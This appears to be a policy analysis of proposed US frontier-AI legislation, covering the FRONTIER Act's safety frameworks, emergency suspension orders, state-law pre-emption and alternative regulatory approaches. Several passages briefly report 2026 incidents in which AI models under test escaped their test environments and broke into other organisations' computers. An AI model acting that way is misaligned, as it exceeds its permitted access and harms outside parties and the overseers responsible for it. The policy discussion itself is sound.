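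The federal bill would require a large developer's framework to cover how the company decides whether to release each frontier model and "whether to internally utilize such model". California requires such a review only when a company decides to use a model "extensively", a word the federal bill omits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not comply just by promising a cursory review of test results.

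The bill also covers training, because a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement works more like a company register than a permit, since the statement gives the developer's name, offices, main owners and contacts, and no clause lets the department reject it because a model is dangerous.

The Commerce Department would license the outside organisations, which could see a very large developer's unredacted records, question its staff and inspect its systems. They would report at least every six months, and their work would cover internal use as well as release. They would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

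That standard could permit some large gambles. Suppose a developer's internal research has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster:

$1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $100 million

If the company expects the research to produce $1 billion in benefits, the model seems to pass. But the company might keep most of the gain while people outside it bear most of the loss. Also, nobody can yet estimate such probabilities with much confidence.

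The thresholds also leave gaps. A company with billions from investors but no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. A larger problem is that the bill would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which the company has disclosed it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions section creates the official who would implement it. That official would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days. The bill provides no budget for this work beyond a registration fee to cover the cost of the register.

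### Emergency orders on internal use

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, and both require more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The federal bill counts help with a weapon if that help is not publicly available, whereas SB 53 counts it if it is expert-level.

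The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

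A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If a developer asked for a hearing on day 10 and lost on day 40, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on current facts.

Until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could hear only a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would remain in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. A provisional order that lasted eighteen days, as Commerce's June controls on Anthropic's models did, would end before a judge could review the evidence for it.

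An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a developer from escaping a suspension by training a near-copy. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and wilfully violating an order could lead to up to ten years in prison.

The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could therefore no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose. It might still send a letter like the one in June by arguing that its concern was foreign military intelligence, and courts would have to decide whether that was really a different ground.

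### Where the proposals stood in December

The House referred H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Trahan revised the proposal in November. By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted it among three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three.

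The SAFE AI Act is another of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

The sponsors emphasise different stages. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Jacobs's office, Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments", which can happen long before release. Maloy wants developers to show they have done the necessary work before their systems "go into wide use". A check at that point would not prevent the escapes Jacobs describes.

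Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would go furthest in regulating release by requiring developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But the requirement, like Hawley and Blumenthal's ban, would not cover a model that its developer kept in-house.

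Senators had been working on a framework since at least September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. The groups asked for binding government standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". That examination would apply earlier than Schiff's approval requirement.

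Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model's "release or use" only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that officials would have to prove the risk to a court. The word "use" could cover internal use, but the draft would give the government less freedom to act than section 8 would.

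Outside evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible but promised to rewrite part of the draft. The draft was not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues singled out in December.

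The proposal most directly concerned with internal use comes from an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. In late October it suggested that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Disclosure would inform officials about the research itself but would not, on its own, let them halt it.

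The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers had already promised independent audits in the September accord.

### Whether federal law should override state law

The most contested part of the June draft was pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, this would have overridden several state laws, including a California law on disclosing summaries of training data. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called pre-emption a "non-starter".

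The case for federal preemption of state law is stronger for training than for most subjects. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in California can affect research that people in Texas want to continue. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, if adopted, would limit AI research nationwide. Differing state reporting deadlines are less of a problem because a company can usually meet the shortest one everywhere.

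Opponents answer that Congress should not replace working rules with weaker ones. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock, who led the 2024 survey of existing federal powers, considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft as written would do more harm than good because its pre-emption is so sweeping.

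The narrower clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models as the clause's targets. California's proposed power to shut down a dangerous model would arguably have survived, because it falls into none of those three categories.

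The July text's pre-emption clause would have taken effect on enactment, but large developers would have had a year to publish federal frameworks and begin audits. Developers could therefore have spent months under neither set of rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal replacement might not survive review.

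It also points out that the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could still report incidents to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect their jobs. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the pre-emption clause and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

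By December the politics had changed considerably, and none of the three leading bills would pre-empt stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". States could go further, but developers would then face different rules on the same training run. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc reports that the company called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

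### Regulating only use

People who want the law to regulate the use of AI models rather than their development argue that training a model harms nobody. They say harms such as a denied loan or a misread scan occur only when someone uses the model, and that existing law then applies and a court can judge an actual injury. Governor Newsom took a version of this position when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

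Development is also hard to define. Researchers constantly retrain models, learn from using them and abandon most experiments. If a developer trained 200 experimental versions in a year and a regulator needed a week to clear each one, the reviews would take one official nearly four years. Even with enough officials, every experiment would start a week late. The delay would also affect safety research, such as training a small model to deceive so that scientists can learn to detect deception.

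The best argument for regulating development comes from the incidents of 2026, in which models being tested broke into other organisations' computers and so caused harm before release. Much of the work models do inside a company, such as changing production code, is also use in the ordinary sense.

Supporters of regulating use can accept this and point to hacking and negligence law. But a victim cannot sue over an intrusion it has not noticed. Damages also do little to deter a disaster that would cost more than the developer is worth.

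A compromise would regulate a model's operational work inside a company as use, but would not regulate training. Hawley and Blumenthal could partly achieve this by changing their definition of "deploy". Officials would still have to distinguish testing from real work, and the law would not protect a model's weights from theft before staff began using the model.

### Regulating the developer

Another approach is to regulate the company rather than each model or use. A model may be fairly safe in a company that limits its permissions and monitors its actions, but dangerous in one that does neither. A law about security, monitoring and staff conduct can also keep applying as a model changes, so nobody has to decide when the changed model counts as a new one.

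*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes examiners who would work inside developers, as federal staff already do at nuclear power plants and weapons factories. Government agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the checking at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet.

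The main objection is that inspectors may not know what good practice is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements of a proposed federal framework, including evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist". An inspector might confirm that a developer ran every promised test without knowing whether the tests could detect a dangerous model.

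Inspection can also fail when the standards are well known. Federal Reserve examiners had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time. AI examiners who depended on developers for access and future jobs might be similarly slow to act.

Spending thresholds can also miss developers of dangerous models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that spent $900 million over three years would not need a framework, even if it had trained a model as dangerous as a larger rival's. Lowering the threshold would cover that developer but would also impose audits on smaller companies, which find them harder to afford.

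These are good reasons to doubt that an examiner could certify a model as safe, but they matter less for ordinary carelessness. An examiner who checked the network before the first run could have found the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests without any theory of safe AI. The case for regulating developers is therefore strongest for security and testing practices, which inspectors already understand in other industries.

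### Requiring only information

A duty to report costs less than restrictions on development and lets researchers continue their work. Officials do not have to decide in advance what is safe, and they can learn which risks deserve a stricter law. The October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would give officials regular evidence of how much AI is helping to build its successors, which release-based laws do not cover.

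Information that companies disclose to the government can do harm if it leaks. A report on how a company automates its research could help competitors, and a copy of its weights could give a foreign state the whole model. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Department demand the weights but contains no special rules for protecting them. The government has failed to protect sensitive records before. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office.

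Lawmakers can reduce this risk by having inspectors examine the data where it is kept. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require its auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and forbid them to copy it. It would also exempt the outside organisations' reports from the Freedom of Information Act. The public would then depend on the company's redacted version, though if officials considered the redactions in those reports too broad, the Under Secretary could review them.

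Developers might also claim that a reporting law violates their freedom of speech. In 2025, Reason described the constitutional protection of AI companies as legally ambiguous. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report publicly on how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a duty to publish its opinions on catastrophic risk is similar. The comparison is weaker for a confidential report of facts, such as the date staff began using a model.

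Even a complete and accurate report may not prevent harm. The September coalition told senators that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding standards. Supporters of a reporting law can reply that officials who know of a danger can at least warn others and ask Congress to act. That reply is reasonable when a risk develops over years, but not when a model could cause a disaster within a week.

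### Allowing emergency orders

Emergency powers are meant to let the government act when it has evidence of a grave and immediate danger, while leaving ordinary research alone. A statute can also set limits that were missing in June 2026, when the Commerce Department relied on an uncertain reading of export law. The American Action Forum observes that without a clear framework, both governments and developers are unsure how to manage advanced systems.

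Section 8 is open to abuse because it would let the Secretary suspend a company's research for up to 45 days, choose the officer who conducts the hearing and make the final decision. Even if the company later won in court, it might by then have lost its lead or some of its researchers. Some critics already suspected that the June letter was a way to punish Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this. The Secretary would have to give reasons, show the developer the evidence and notify Congress within three days. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order over the same activity only if the facts were materially different. But none of these limits is as strong as early review by an independent judge.

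Anthropic's draft would provide that review by requiring officials to go to court. Its critics worry about delay, but federal judges can already grant a temporary restraining order within hours. An order granted without notice to the other side normally expires after 14 days. Congress could let an emergency order take effect at once and require a judge to examine the evidence within a similar period. Providing the judge with security clearance procedures and technical advice would take preparation, but it would not require a new legal theory.

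A harder problem with the emergency power is that, without reports or outside examiners, the Secretary might learn of an internal model only after it had caused harm. The word "imminent" also excludes dangers that build slowly. As in California's law, faster AI research is not itself a listed danger, so the Secretary could act only once that research produced a model that threatened an attack, a weapon or a loss of control.
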